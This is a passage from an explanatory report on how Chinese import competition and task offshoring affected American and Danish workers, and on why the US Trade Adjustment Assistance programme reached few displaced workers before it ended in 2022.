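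The evidence on immigrants is less settled than the tables suggest. *Trading Places*, a 2025 article by Autor, Dorn and Hanson based on census surveys, found that the number of immigrants fell in exposed places relative to others between 2000 and 2018, and that total population was flat or slightly down. One possible reason for the conflict with *Places versus People* is that only *Trading Places* adjusts for the number of immigrants each zone had in 2000. Exposed zones had few, so if immigrants were spreading into new parts of the country anyway, the estimates in *Places versus People* could include some of that spread as an effect of trade. Resolving this would not change the estimated loss of factory jobs, but it might change the estimated size of the recovery.

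### What happened to the factory workers of 2000

Autor and colleagues also followed the people who worked in manufacturing in 2000 and were still under 65 in 2019. For every 1,000 of them, one more standard deviation of exposure had these effects by 2019:

- 12 fewer still worked in manufacturing in the same zone (1.19 points).
- 16 fewer worked in another zone (1.63 points).
- 25 more did other work in the same zone (2.49 points).

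That leaves about 3 fewer with any job, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In 2010 the gap was close to 10. Most of the factory workers who left manufacturing therefore found work eventually, and the lasting damage was to their pay.

The economists sorted the workers by where their 2000 earnings fell in the national distribution, then looked at who had a job in 2019 and who had one paying enough to be in the top third by 2000 standards. These are the effects of a standard deviation of exposure, in percentage points:

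| Earnings in 2000 | Has a job in 2019 | Has a top-third job in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | −0.88 | −1.56 |
| Middle third | −0.57 | −1.92 |
| Top third | −0.14 | −0.12 |

Pay usually rises with age and with the economy, so many workers who started in the lower two-thirds would have expected to move up, but fewer did in exposed places. The best-paid workers also lost top-third jobs in local factories, but their gains in such jobs in other sectors or zones almost exactly offset those losses.

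About two-thirds of the middle group's lost progress was among people still in manufacturing in the same zone in 2019. They may never have been out of work, and compensation paid only after a layoff would miss them, even though their losses are as real as those of someone who moved from a furniture factory to a supermarket.

All these figures are averages over every factory worker in a zone, including those whose products faced no Chinese competition, so they almost certainly understate the harm to people who lost their jobs.

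### Earnings lost between 1992 and 2007

An earlier study gave a closer view of displaced workers by measuring exposure through each worker's industry instead of the place where they worked. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.12 in that study's data, partly because the data measured local exposure poorly.

In *Trade Adjustment* (2014), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used Social Security records for a random 1% of American workers. Their main sample was 508,129 people with steady work from 1988 to 1991. They noted each person's industry in 1991, measured how much Chinese imports grew in that industry by 2007, and added up the person's earnings from 1992 to 2007, wherever they worked. They compared people who were alike in age, sex, race, time with their employer, past pay and the size of their firm, but had started in different industries. They used the same eight-country instrument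 as the local studies.

For a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of exposure, the Chinese share of the market grew by 7.30 percentage points. At the 25th percentile it grew by 0.62. Each extra point reduced total earnings over the period by 6.864% of one year's starting pay, so the difference between the two workers is:

6.864 × (7.30 − 0.62) ≈ 46% of a year's pay

A worker who earned $30,000 a year at the start would have lost about $13,800 over the 16 years, an average of just under 3% of starting pay a year. The more exposed worker also spent half a month longer with federal disability benefits as the main source of income.

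Losses averaged 46% of a year's pay, but some workers lost very little and others lost much more. Losses were largest for workers who started on low wages, had been with their employer for a short time or had worked irregularly. High-wage workers changed employers with little loss. Earlier research on mass layoffs, by contrast, had found fairly even losses across types of worker. A flat payment to everyone in an exposed industry would have given a lot of money to people who barely needed it.

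The main reason seems to be where people went next. Low-wage workers who left one factory mostly found work in another, often in an industry that Chinese exporters were about to enter. High-wage workers were more likely to leave manufacturing. In a draft of the study, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2013) also found that high-wage workers were less likely to leave their original firm during a mass layoff. *Places versus People* also finds that the best-paid workers were harmed least. It uses different records and a different measure of exposure, so the agreement makes the pattern fairly convincing.

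Because the 2014 study compares workers in different industries, it cannot detect a fall in pay that affected all low-skilled workers equally. Its data also end in 2007, before the recession. The most exposed workers' loss could therefore be higher than 46%.

### Why so few people left

Contrary to the old consensus, Autor and colleagues found that workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job in another zone. They also found that the number of workers arriving from other zones fell by more, so migration reduced local employment on balance, but the drop in arrivals did not help anyone who had lost a factory job.

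They consider three explanations and do not choose between them.

The first explanation is that people stayed because of family and friends, or because they could not afford to move. The differences between groups fit this fairly well. White workers and people without degrees became much less mobile, while college graduates moved more, in both directions. In *Trading Places*, Autor and colleagues found that a one-point increase in import exposure reduced the immigrant population by about 4% between 2000 and 2018. The effect on the US-born population was less than 1% and indistinguishable from zero. Immigrants have already moved once and usually have fewer relatives nearby. These differences do not show whether money or family mattered more.

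Workers may also have stayed because it became cheaper to do so as house prices fell in exposed places. Government benefits may have made up for some lost pay, but the evidence that they kept people in place is weak. In their 2021 paper, Autor and colleagues found that benefits replaced only a very small part of the lost income, and that most of the increase was in Social Security and Medicare, which mainly go to older people. Housing costs are a more plausible reason, particularly for a homeowner in Hickory whose house would no longer sell for enough to buy one in Charlotte, but neither paper tests this directly.

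Kirill Borusyak, Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak propose instead that the places people would have moved to were suffering too. A furniture worker's contacts and skills, for example, may be most useful in other furniture towns. The fall in arrivals is consistent with this, because it shows that workers avoid places with heavy import competition. But the records do not show where the people who stopped arriving would have come from. The idea also does not easily explain why immigrants left when their native-born neighbours did not, unless many of the immigrants went abroad.

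Little migration was needed. *Trading Places* compares a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. To match the less exposed zone's employment rate, the more exposed zone would have had to lose about an extra half a percentage point of its working-age population per decade, without losing any more jobs. Immigrants were more willing to leave, but they supplied only about 17.5% of the adjustment needed because there were too few of them. They made up 8.5% of working-age people in the more exposed zone and 14.1% in the less exposed one. Most of the factories were there before large numbers of less-educated immigrants arrived from Latin America.

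Some people without a college education did leave the affected places, but their departures did not become clear in the data until 2012, more than a decade after the shock began and too late for workers displaced at 50.

### Why the damage lasted

In 2021, Autor and colleagues tested and rejected one simple explanation, that Chinese competition kept getting worse. China's manufacturing exports grew more than 8 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's from 1991 to 2010, then slightly slower from 2010 to 2018. Including Vietnam and other Southeast Asian exporters did not change this conclusion.

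The economists found some support for two other explanations. Towns with few college graduates did worse, probably because the industries that were growing nationally needed graduates. Towns that depended on a few industries also did worse, because one factory's closure can deprive the others of suppliers and skilled workers. The economists did not claim that these explained everything.

The effects of other local shocks have lasted as long. Employment rates in American coal regions were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to shrink in 1980, and the places worst affected by the Great Recession still had lower employment rates ten years after it ended. The effects of Chinese competition were larger than those of either. In all three cases, government aid designed for a short transition would have run out before the effects ended.

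Aid to places instead of people has a different weakness, because money that helped an exposed town create jobs after 2010 would have gone partly to its former factory workers, who had stayed, and partly to young people and newcomers who took new jobs there without having lost one.

### Harm outside work

Job losses also affected people who had never worked in a factory. Leo Feler and Mine Senses found that import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services, which makes a town less attractive to employers. In exposed places, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found more children living in poverty and with a single parent, and Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found more deaths linked to drugs and alcohol.

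Most of this evidence ends around 2007, before the jobs came back. Nobody has yet established whether job growth after 2010 lowered the death rates, or what became of the children who grew up poor. Workers' earnings records don't include these losses, so even replacing all their lost wages would not have compensated for them.

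## What the offshoring of tasks and services did to workers

Hickory's furniture workers faced import competition when shops bought cheaper chairs from abroad. In offshoring, the workers' own employer sends their tasks abroad, and in the 2000s many Americans feared that programmers, bookkeepers and call-centre staff would soon lose their jobs this way.

### When a firm moves a task

Trade theory had long dealt with finished goods. *Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) treats each product as the result of many tasks, any of which a firm can do at home or abroad. Foreign workers are cheaper, but distance makes it harder to give instructions and check results. The paper measures this difficulty in extra labour. A task that takes one hour at home takes βt(i) hours abroad, where t(i) is how hard task i is to do at a distance. β is the same for every task and falls when communication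 and transport improve.

Line the tasks up from the easiest to move to the hardest. The firm sends tasks abroad until it reaches a task, called I, that costs the same in both places:

w = βt(I)w*

The home wage is w and the foreign wage is w*.

Suppose an insurer pays workers $30 an hour in Ohio and $6 an hour in India. It saves money by moving any task that takes fewer than five hours in India for each hour in Ohio. The table shows three tasks that each take an hour in Ohio, before and after better communications reduce β by a third.

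| Task | Hours in India, before | Cost | Hours in India, after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in claims | 1.5 | $9 | 1 | $6 |
| Answering billing questions | 3 | $18 | 2 | $12 |
| Settling disputed claims | 6 | $36 | 4 | $24 |

At first the insurer keeps the disputed claims in Ohio, and the three tasks cost it $57. After β falls, it moves those claims offshore too, and the cost drops to $42. AI can reduce β further, and it adds the price of doing the task without a worker to the comparison.

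Economists have variously suggested that a task is easy to move abroad when it follows fixed rules, when it needs only instructions that can be written down, or when its result doesn't have to be delivered in person. None of these traits closely matches how much education the task requires. Reading a hospital's scans takes more schooling than cleaning its floors, but may be easier to move abroad.

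### How offshoring can raise wages at home

Of the insurer's $15 saving, $9 comes from typing and billing, which had already left Ohio, so nobody there lost a job for that part. When β falls only slightly, nearly all the saving comes from tasks already offshored, because the tasks that newly move cost about the same in either country. Lower costs let firms cut prices and sell more, so they need more people for the tasks that stay. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect. In their simplest case, a small country that cannot influence world prices, it raises the wages of the low-skilled workers whose tasks are leaving.

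Other forces push the other way. The full expression for the percentage change in the low-skilled wage is:

ŵ = −Ω̂ + μ₁p̂ − μ₂ dI/(1 − I)

A hat means a percentage change, and μ₁ and μ₂ depend on the structure of the economy.

- **Productivity.** Ω is what a firm pays for its low-skilled tasks as a share of their cost if it did them all at home. For the insurer it falls from 63% to 47%. A fall in Ω raises the wage.
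- **Prices.** p is the relative price of goods that take a lot of low-skilled labour. Offshoring makes those goods cheaper to produce, so p tends to fall and the wage with it, as Stolper and Samuelson's theorem predicts.
- **Displacement.** I is the share of low-skilled tasks done abroad. When it rises, the people who did those tasks need other work. A rise from 20% to 25% affects the labour market like a 6.7% increase in the number of low-skilled workers.

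The productivity effect is zero before any tasks are offshored and small when only a few have been. The first wave of a new kind of offshoring therefore displaces workers with little productivity gain to offset the harm, and any general rise in wages comes later. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg also describe their small-country case as artificial, because better communications reached all the rich countries at the same time and so changed world prices.

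For compensation, the theory's larger gap is its assumption that displaced workers find new jobs at the going wage. It can predict whether claims clerks as a group will earn more, but not what happens to a clerk whose job went to India. The China shock gives good reason to doubt that she found another job at that wage.

### Blinder's forecast and what happened

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily an employer could move the work abroad. He estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were potentially offshorable, or would be within a decade or two. He explicitly did not estimate how many would go, but in a talk at the Chicago Fed that November he said he expected offshoring to become "a very large phenomenon", driven by better communications and the rise of India and China.

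The rankings rested on personal judgement, so Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, tried a household survey. They combined people's descriptions of their own jobs with ratings by professional coders, and every measure again put about 25% of jobs in the offshorable group. The measures agreed less on which jobs those were. The three they preferred gave the same answer for 70% to 80% of jobs, compared with the 62.5% expected if two measures each picked a quarter of all jobs at random. A government that had wanted to warn or retrain the people at risk would have had trouble identifying them.

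Adam Ozimek checked the forecast twelve years later in *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019). The jobs Blinder had rated most at risk had not tended to lose more employment than others, but they had become increasingly likely to be done remotely. Ozimek argues that Blinder and others had missed the possibility that work that could move abroad could instead be done from home in the United States. Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, a website where firms hire remote freelancers, so he had a professional interest in that conclusion.

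The result is strong evidence against the idea that offshoring would eliminate whole white-collar occupations, but weaker evidence about what happened to individual workers. An occupation can employ as many people as before even if thousands lose their jobs, because others, perhaps younger or in other cities, find new ones. Similarly, American places exposed to the China shock later regained jobs, but most of their former factory workers did not get them.

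Employment figures would also miss any effect of the threat of offshoring. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to labour unions, used Blinder's analysis to estimate that 25 to 30 million jobs could be offshored. It argued that an employer that could hire abroad has more bargaining power over wages even if it never does so.

### Danish workers whose employers offshored

To measure how offshoring affects individual workers, economists need records that link each worker to an employer and each employer to its foreign purchases. *The Wage Effects of Offshoring* (Hummels, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2013) used such records from Denmark for 1995 to 2006. It studied manufacturers that both imported and exported, which employed 50% to 70% of the country's manufacturing workers, and counted a firm as offshoring when it imported goods similar to those it sold.

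Successful firms tend to import more and pay higher wages, so a simple comparison of firms would make offshoring look good for wages. Hummels and colleagues avoided this problem by using the fact that Danish firms import very different things, so that the typical imported input had only one Danish buyer. If only one Danish firm buys titanium hinges from Japan, a change in Japanese supply or shipping costs alters that firm's offshoring for reasons unrelated to how well it is run.

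When such outside events raised a firm's offshoring by 10%, with its exports held constant, it employed about 2% fewer people and sold about 1.4% more, so the same firms cut jobs and became more productive. The cuts fell mainly on workers without a college-level education. Among those who kept their jobs, the same rise in offshoring reduced the hourly pay of low-skilled workers by about 0.2% and raised that of high-skilled workers by about 0.3%. People in routine jobs lost more. People whose work drew on mathematics, social science or languages gained, but engineers and natural scientists did no better than average.

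Exporting raised pay for everyone, and about half of the low-skilled workers gained overall when Hummels and colleagues counted both exporting and offshoring. But these figures cover only workers who stayed with their firm.

For five years, the economists followed everyone a firm had employed just before its offshoring rose, including those who left. They scaled the results to a firm that doubled its offshoring.

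| Group | Total change over five years, as a share of one year's income |
|---|---|
| Low-skilled, average | −4% to −12%, depending on the measure of income |
| High-skilled, average | −1% to +5%, depending on the measure of income |
| People who left in the first year, both skill groups | Worse than −50% |

The average low-skilled worker's loss of hourly pay was largest in the second year, at 3.9%, and had shrunk to 1.1% by the fifth. Denmark's unemployment benefits are fairly generous, but when Hummels and colleagues added them to earnings, the low-skilled loss fell only from 4.15% to 4.04%. Much of the loss was lower pay for people still in work, which unemployment benefits do not cover.

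The workers who left were younger, less experienced and slightly worse paid than their colleagues, so some of their loss might have come anyway. But Hummels and colleagues also compared people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, and an earlier version of the study reports that workers displaced from offshoring firms lost more than other displaced workers and took longer to find new jobs. One explanation is that other employers in the country are giving up the same tasks and no longer need workers with those skills.

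### American multinationals

American studies of offshoring disagree even about whether it raises or lowers employment. Kovak, Oldenski and Sly (2021), in *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms*, used data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate the effect of treaties that stopped two governments from taxing the same profits. A new treaty made it cheaper for an American company to employ people at its subsidiary in the other country, and the companies had not chosen when the treaties took effect.

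When a treaty led a company's foreign subsidiaries to employ 10% more people, the company employed 1.3% more people in the United States. Even if workers in one country can substitute for workers in the other, both workforces can grow, because a company with lower costs sells more. An earlier study by Mihir Desai, Fritz Foley and James Hines estimated the US gain at 6.55%. Foreign hiring probably didn't cause all of that gain, since a company with a popular product hires both at home and abroad.

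The average does not show what happened at the firms where Americans were most likely to lose work. In the fuller 2018 version, Kovak and colleagues found that companies expanding existing subsidiaries accounted for the job growth, while those opening new ones showed no significant change. That fits the theory, in which the gains come from tasks that had already moved abroad. Where subsidiaries sold their output back to the American parent, other American firms in the same industry cut jobs, probably because they had been suppliers or competitors. Across a whole industry, the job gain was less than a tenth of the gain inside the multinationals.

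Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar found the opposite, that offshoring reduced domestic employment. They studied American manufacturing plants, so their data leave out company headquarters, where any extra hiring in design, sales or management would mostly occur. Unlike Kovak and colleagues, they could also observe purchases from unrelated foreign suppliers and firms setting up abroad for the first time. Kovak and colleagues attribute the disagreement to these differences, which probably explain much of it. Both studies would be right about a company that closed a plant in Indiana and added staff at its head office in Chicago, but the head-office jobs would not help the plant's machinists.

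### White-collar workers and imports from India and China

This evidence comes mainly from manufacturing. For services, the most direct American study is *A sorted tale of globalization* (Liu and Trefler, 2019), which examines what happened when firms bought services such as programming and accounting from unrelated suppliers in India and China. Liu and Trefler saw this as the first time that educated American workers had competed with educated but low-paid workers.

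The US Bureau of Economic Analysis asks firms what kinds of service they buy abroad. Liu and Trefler matched each kind to the occupations that do such work in the US. They used a large household survey, which interviews some of the same people a year apart, to see who had changed occupation, lost a job or taken a pay cut between 1996 and 2007. They called a move "down" if the new occupation paid less on average than the old one.

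| Effect of ten years' growth in service imports from India and China | Without the growth | With it |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers moving down | 21% | 28% |
| White-collar workers moving up | 17% | 23% |
| White-collar unemployment rate | 3.0% | 3.5% (imprecise) |

Average white-collar earnings fell by only 1%, but they fell by 15% for people who moved to lower-paying jobs and by 47% for those who became unemployed. Growing sales of American services abroad partly offset the effects on job changes and unemployment.

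The estimated size of these effects has changed considerably between versions of the research. A 2008 draft by the same economists, *Much Ado About Nothing*, found tiny losses and a small net gain. They later withdrew that conclusion, and a 2017 version put the average loss at 2.3% and the rise in unemployment at almost one percentage point. Both later versions found a small average loss but large losses for people who had to change occupation or lost their jobs. Research on other countries is sparse, though Ingo Geishecker and Holger Görg found that service offshoring in Britain raised skilled workers' wages and lowered unskilled workers' wages.

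### Whether the losses were as local and as lasting

Service offshoring probably did not damage particular places the way Chinese imports did. Most industries need bookkeeping and customer service, so the work at risk was scattered across the country, while furniture-making was concentrated in a few towns. Employment held up in the occupations Ozimek studied. Kovak and colleagues found that where a metropolitan area's industries expanded their foreign workforce by 10%, total employment in the area rose by 0.67%, although they warn that areas with few multinationals were more likely to lose out. Their estimate covers offshoring in general, so it is of little use for judging what happened to a town that depended on one call centre.

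It is less certain how long individual workers' losses lasted. Autor and colleagues followed factory workers for 19 years, but the Danish study stopped after five, when the average loss was shrinking. Liu and Trefler's survey compares each person only with the year before, so it can't show whether a programmer who took a 15% pay cut in 2004 recovered by 2008 or never did.

Better data are hard to get because a service can cross a border without anyone recording it. Customs records the value, product code and country of origin of imported goods. But when an insurer's own office in India starts answering its billing questions, the work arrives by telephone. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg note that some trade in tasks, especially in business services, "leaves no paper trail". Official surveys capture some of this trade. Real American imports of business, professional and technical services grew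 by more than 66% between 1997 and 2004, but a national total by type of service does not show which office in which town lost the work.

Applications for government aid can fill part of the gap, because displaced workers have to name their employer and explain where the work went. Im, Shen and Yoo (2024) used Trade Adjustment Assistance records to study how offshoring affected local labour markets. But the programme did not cover service workers for most of the period when Americans worried about losing office jobs to India, so its records contain little about them.

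## How workers qualified for trade adjustment assistance, and why few did

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was a cause-based scheme, meaning that it helped only workers who could show that a particular cause, in this case trade, had put them out of work. A furniture worker in Hickory who lost his job to imports could not apply on his own, as he would for unemployment insurance. A group of workers first had to show that trade was the cause before each of them could apply for money or training.

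### Proving that trade caused the layoff

Suppose that a furniture factory in Hickory lays off 200 people on 1 March 2005. The company, a union, a state or local employment office, or any three of the workers can petition the US Department of Labor for trade adjustment assistance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied this process for fiscal years 2004 to 2006, when Chinese imports were growing fast. Its report, *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007), found that the department received 8,086 petitions in those three years, but nobody counted the layoffs for which no one filed a petition.

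An investigator contacts company officials, surveys the factory's customers and looks at import figures for the industry. Under the rules of 2005, the workers had to have made an "article", meaning a product, and the layoffs had to affect a significant share of the workforce. The investigator also had to find one of these links to trade:

- Imports of similar goods had risen, the factory's sales or output had fallen, and the imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs.
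- The company had moved production abroad, either to a country with a trade agreement or trade preferences, or to any other country if imports of the goods had risen or were likely to.
- The factory had lost business with another firm whose workers had already qualified. A parts supplier could use this route wherever the competition came from, but a firm that did final assembly could use it only if the trade was with Canada or Mexico.

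Rising imports accounted for most of the petitions that succeeded, and moves abroad for 38%.

Workers rarely had the evidence, because sales figures and sourcing plans belong to the employer. Software workers at IBM, for example, said their jobs had gone to Canada. According to the ruling in *Former Employees of IBM Corp. v. United States Sec'y of Labor* (2005), the department took all its facts from two people, one of the workers and an IBM staff lawyer.

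Of the 8,086 petitions, the department dropped about 900 without an investigation, in some cases because no company official was available to supply information. It investigated 7,149 and certified 4,685, or about two-thirds. Workers appealed 16% of the initial denials and won about a third of those appeals, often because they supplied new facts. Some workers who didn't appeal would probably have won too, though perhaps less often, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Luck also played a part, because some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry, according to research by the economist Benjamin Hyman that Leibenluft describes.

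### From certification to payment

Certification only made the 200 people eligible to apply. The state asked the employer for a list of names and wrote to each worker. Those who responded could get up to 130 weeks of training, small grants for job searches and moving, and up to 104 weeks of income support after the usual 26 weeks of unemployment insurance.

To keep the extended income support, a worker had to enrol in training, or get a waiver, by 16 weeks after the layoff or 8 weeks after certification, whichever was later. If the Hickory union petitions on 1 April and the investigation takes 32 days, which was the average, certification comes on 3 May. The workers then have until 28 June, eight weeks after certification, because 16 weeks after the layoff is 21 June. In that time the state has to find them and help them choose a new occupation. Nearly three-quarters of states told GAO that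 the deadline was a challenge, and about as many had said in an earlier survey that workers at least occasionally missed it and lost the income support. GAO had asked the department to track missed deadlines, but the department had not begun to do so by April 2007.

Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead of training. It paid half the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who had earned $40,000 and took a job at $28,000 would get $6,000 a year, subject to that limit. But the worker had to find the new job within 26 weeks of the layoff (by 30 August for Hickory). If the union had not petitioned until August, the deadline would have passed before the department certified anyone. A caseworker told GAO of such a case. The scheme paid out $16.7 million in 2006, while the Congressional Budget Office had forecast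 $85 million a year.

A tax credit also covered 65% of health insurance premiums, but many laid-off workers could not afford the other 35%. In North Carolina, a typical family policy from a former employer cost $770 a month. The worker's share was $270, a quarter of the average unemployment benefit, and the worker had to pay the full $770 for up to three months before the credit began.

| Stage, fiscal years 2004 to 2006 | Number |
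|---|---|
| Petitions filed | 8,086 |
| Petitions investigated | 7,149 |
| Petitions certified | 4,685 |
| Workers covered by certified petitions | about 400,000 |
| Enrolments in training | 124,633 |
| New users of the advance health credit, 2006 only | about 6,900 |
| New users of wage insurance, calendar 2006 only | about 3,200 |

The largest drop came after certification, with about 31 training enrolments for every 100 workers covered. Some of the rest found jobs quickly and needed no help, but the figures do not separate them from people who never opened the letter, missed the deadline or could not afford to spend two years in a classroom.

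### How changes in the law opened and closed the programme

The 1962 law set a harder test. Workers had to show both that imports were the major cause of their layoff and that trade agreements had caused those imports. Congress had tightened the wording during negotiations, and the tariff commission that ran the scheme interpreted it even more strictly. Leibenluft adds that the White House seemed to neglect the scheme. The commission rejected all the early petitions and certified its first in November 1969.

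In 1974, Congress loosened the eligibility test and required a decision within 60 days. The government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980 alone. Then President Reagan proposed cuts, Congress reduced the allowances, and officials judged petitions more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Applications also fell, and one expert thought many people wrongly believed the government had abolished the programme.

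Approvals recovered only partly after a long-term renewal in 1986. Congress extended eligibility to workers at parts suppliers in 2002 and to service workers in 2009. The 2009 changes also offered people in training up to two and a half years of allowances. The recession added to layoffs, and the government certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980.

Service workers lost this coverage when narrower rules returned in January 2014, and those rules stayed in force until a renewal in June 2015 (Congressional Research Service, 2021). That renewal had its own expiry dates.

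| Date of a new petition | Factory job lost to imports | Service job moved abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 to early 2009 | Could qualify | Could not |
| 2009 to 2013 | Could qualify | Could qualify |
| January 2014 to June 2015 | Could qualify | Could not |
| Mid-2015 to June 2021 | Could qualify | Could qualify |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | Could qualify | Could not |
| Since July 2022 | Could not | Could not |

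### Whether software was an article

In 2006, the department rejected 359 petitions, 44% of that year's denials, because the workers had not made an article. Most came from airport services, such as aircraft maintenance, and business services, such as programming. Software was hard to classify under the older rules. The department treated a program on a disc as a product, but the same program sent over a network as a service.

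Programmers at Computer Sciences Corporation challenged this distinction after the company moved work on its insurance software from East Hartford, Connecticut, to India. They petitioned on 22 September 2003, according to the judgment in *Former Employees of Computer Sciences Corporation v. United States Secretary of Labor*, and the Labor Department turned them down on 24 October. They appealed to the US Court of International Trade, and the department reconsidered. In July 2004, it reported that the copying and storing of the software had stayed in the United States and that the packing had not moved to India. In April 2005, the court told the department to find out whether the workers had written code and, if so, whether that work had gone to India. The department refused them again, saying they had made no article.

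In January 2006, Judge Nicholas Tsoucalas ordered the Labor Department to reconsider its view that software code had to be on a physical medium to count as a product, and the department dropped that requirement. Four former employees became eligible, according to Network Computing's *Feds Relent, Give Benefits To Programmers Who Lose Jobs To Offshoring*. Their claim had taken about two and a half years, roughly as long as full income support would have lasted.

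The courts had not always sided with the programmers. In November 2005, the Court of International Trade upheld the denial of a petition from workers at the publisher Gale Group. But in July 2006 the department told the court that it now recognised "tangible and intangible articles", and GAO reported that the department was approving more software petitions. The change did not help call-centre agents or bookkeepers, whose work would not have counted as an article even on a disc, and they had to wait until 2009 to become eligible.

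### The end of the programme

Service workers lost the right to file new petitions on 1 July 2021. Groups certified before that date kept their benefits. The 2015 law had scheduled a one-year return to narrower rules, followed by termination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). The Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) reports that the narrower rules shut out more than 40,000 people during that year, mostly service workers, plus about 23,000 factory workers whose jobs had moved to China and other countries without an American trade agreement.

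On 1 July 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the department lost the power to certify workers. About 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee belonged to a group that was already certified, but they still had their jobs on that date, so they received no assistance when they were laid off. Older workers who had met every condition for wage insurance but had not yet received a first payment also lost their chance to get it, according to the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for Workers Program Phase-out Termination Frequently Asked Questions* (2023).

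Petitions kept arriving, and the number the Department of Labor could not process rose from 669 by April 2024 to 1,147, covering 192,296 workers, by March 2025. The list includes the call-centre companies Teleperformance, TTEC and Concentrix, along with Google, Cisco and Intuit. It omits the reasons for the layoffs, so whether offshoring, AI or weak sales caused them is unclear from it. It also overstates how many workers would have qualified. The worker numbers come from the petitioners, the list includes a Red Lobster restaurant group, and two entries a week apart each list 101 IBM workers in the same Georgia district.

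In September 2026, the Department of Labor still said on its website that it could not issue decisions or accept new petitions. It had closed the online filing system in May 2025, though the same page listed fax numbers for people who still wanted to send a petition. The second Trump administration has proposed ending the programme.

### Coverage compared with the jobs lost

Autor and colleagues estimate that the China shock eliminated up to 2 million jobs. Leibenluft compares this with TAA's reach from 2004 to 2006, when the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

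The comparison is a little unfair to TAA because it sets job losses over several years against annual figures for the program. Spread evenly over 2000 to 2007, the 2 million lost jobs come to nearly 290,000 a year. The number of workers covered was about 45% of that annual figure, and the number entering training was about 15%.

These percentages are rough. They overstate the programme's reach because it also covered workers hurt by imports from other countries and by production moving abroad. But the estimate of lost jobs includes some that disappeared when a worker retired and the factory hired no replacement, and nobody needed compensation for those. Still, the figures support the conclusion that most of the people hurt never entered training, and that a large share were never eligible to apply.

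### Where the cost went instead

Other government programmes paid far more than TAA in the places that lost factory jobs. The 2013 estimates, summarised in Autor's article for IZA World of Labor, again compare zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure. TAA payments rose by only $0.23 more per resident in the more exposed zone, while spending on medical benefits, income assistance, and Social Security retirement and disability benefits rose by over $45 more.

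Across all programmes, benefits rose by about $6 per resident for every extra $100 of import exposure per worker. Larkfield, the invented furniture town, has $3,420 more exposure per worker than Stowbridge, so each Larkfield resident would receive about $205 more.

Alden (2016) points out in *How to help workers laid low by trade* that spending on disability insurance alone rose 30 times as much as spending on TAA, which would be about $7 per resident. Disability insurance pays people whose health prevents them from working, so a furniture worker with a bad back did not have to prove that he had lost his job to Chinese imports. But he did have to show that he could not work, and few people who join the programme ever take a job again. The United States spent much more to support people outside the labour force than to help them back into it.

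Some of the $45 would have gone to people who were never displaced, such as older residents who retired early or families who became poor enough for public health insurance.

### Why so few workers got help

The need to prove the cause shut out some workers directly. In 2006, the department investigated 2,232 petitions and denied 825, including 359 from workers who had made no article. The other 466, about a fifth of all petitions investigated, failed mostly because investigators found no sufficient link to trade. These denials alone are too few to explain why so few workers qualified. But the requirement also meant that nobody could get help until someone had filed a petition, and workers without a union had to know that they could file one. Under a partial remedy that Congress considered in 2007, as GAO described it, three certified petitions from one industry within 180 days would trigger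 an investigation of the whole industry, and its later layoffs could then qualify automatically.

The test was also easy to tighten without anyone outside the programme noticing. Approvals collapsed after 1980, falling far more than a change in the causes of layoffs could explain. Part of the drop came from stricter criteria and the rest from officials' decisions.

Slow decisions mattered less than critics suggest, at least by the 2000s. The department met its 40-day limit for 77% of petitions, and when it missed, it was usually only a day late. Workers could still wait months or years between layoff and help, as Leibenluft writes they often did, because the limit ran from the petition, not the layoff. The delay most hurt workers seeking benefits with a deadline that ran from the layoff, such as wage insurance.

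More people probably missed out on benefits because they lacked information than because decisions were slow. In five layoffs that GAO examined, many workers did not know about wage insurance or the health credit. States could not spend their training money on advisers, and one local official described a single caseworker who covered three counties and about 1,000 workers. North Carolina, which paid a call centre to explain the benefits, had nearly a quarter of the country's users of the advance health credit, though it also had the most people who might be eligible. The best evidence comes from after the shutdown, when states enrolled 1,672 new participants between July 2022 and September 2023 by seeking out workers from groups certified earlier. Many of them had lost their jobs years before.

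The main problem with training money in 2006 was poor distribution among states rather than a shortage. States had spent or committed only about 62% of that year's funds by the end of the year. Between 2004 and 2006, the number of trade-affected workers fell by about 80% in Kansas and rose by about 80% in Missouri, yet the department cut both states' next allocation by about 15%. Thirteen states had used less than 1% of their funds and together still received $41 million the following year. Unstable funding did more harm in the 1980s, when states had to apply for administrative money every year and so could not hire permanent staff.

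Weak political support explains the programme's end and much of its earlier instability. Congress usually renewed TAA as part of a bargain over trade deals, so its supporters had the most power when a president wanted authority to negotiate. Unions had backed the bargain in 1962, but by the 1970s they were calling the programme "burial insurance". In 2015, Democrats in Congress voted against TAA to try to deny President Obama that authority, but the vote was later reversed. Opponents on the other side objected that the money might go to people whom trade had not hurt. The House passed bills in November 2021 and February 2022 that would have widened TAA and extended it to 2028, but no extension had become law when the programme closed that summer. A separate proposal by Senator Gary Peters to cover automation, which Dunn mentions in an article on AI and job loss, had made no progress either.

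## What the assistance did for the workers who received it

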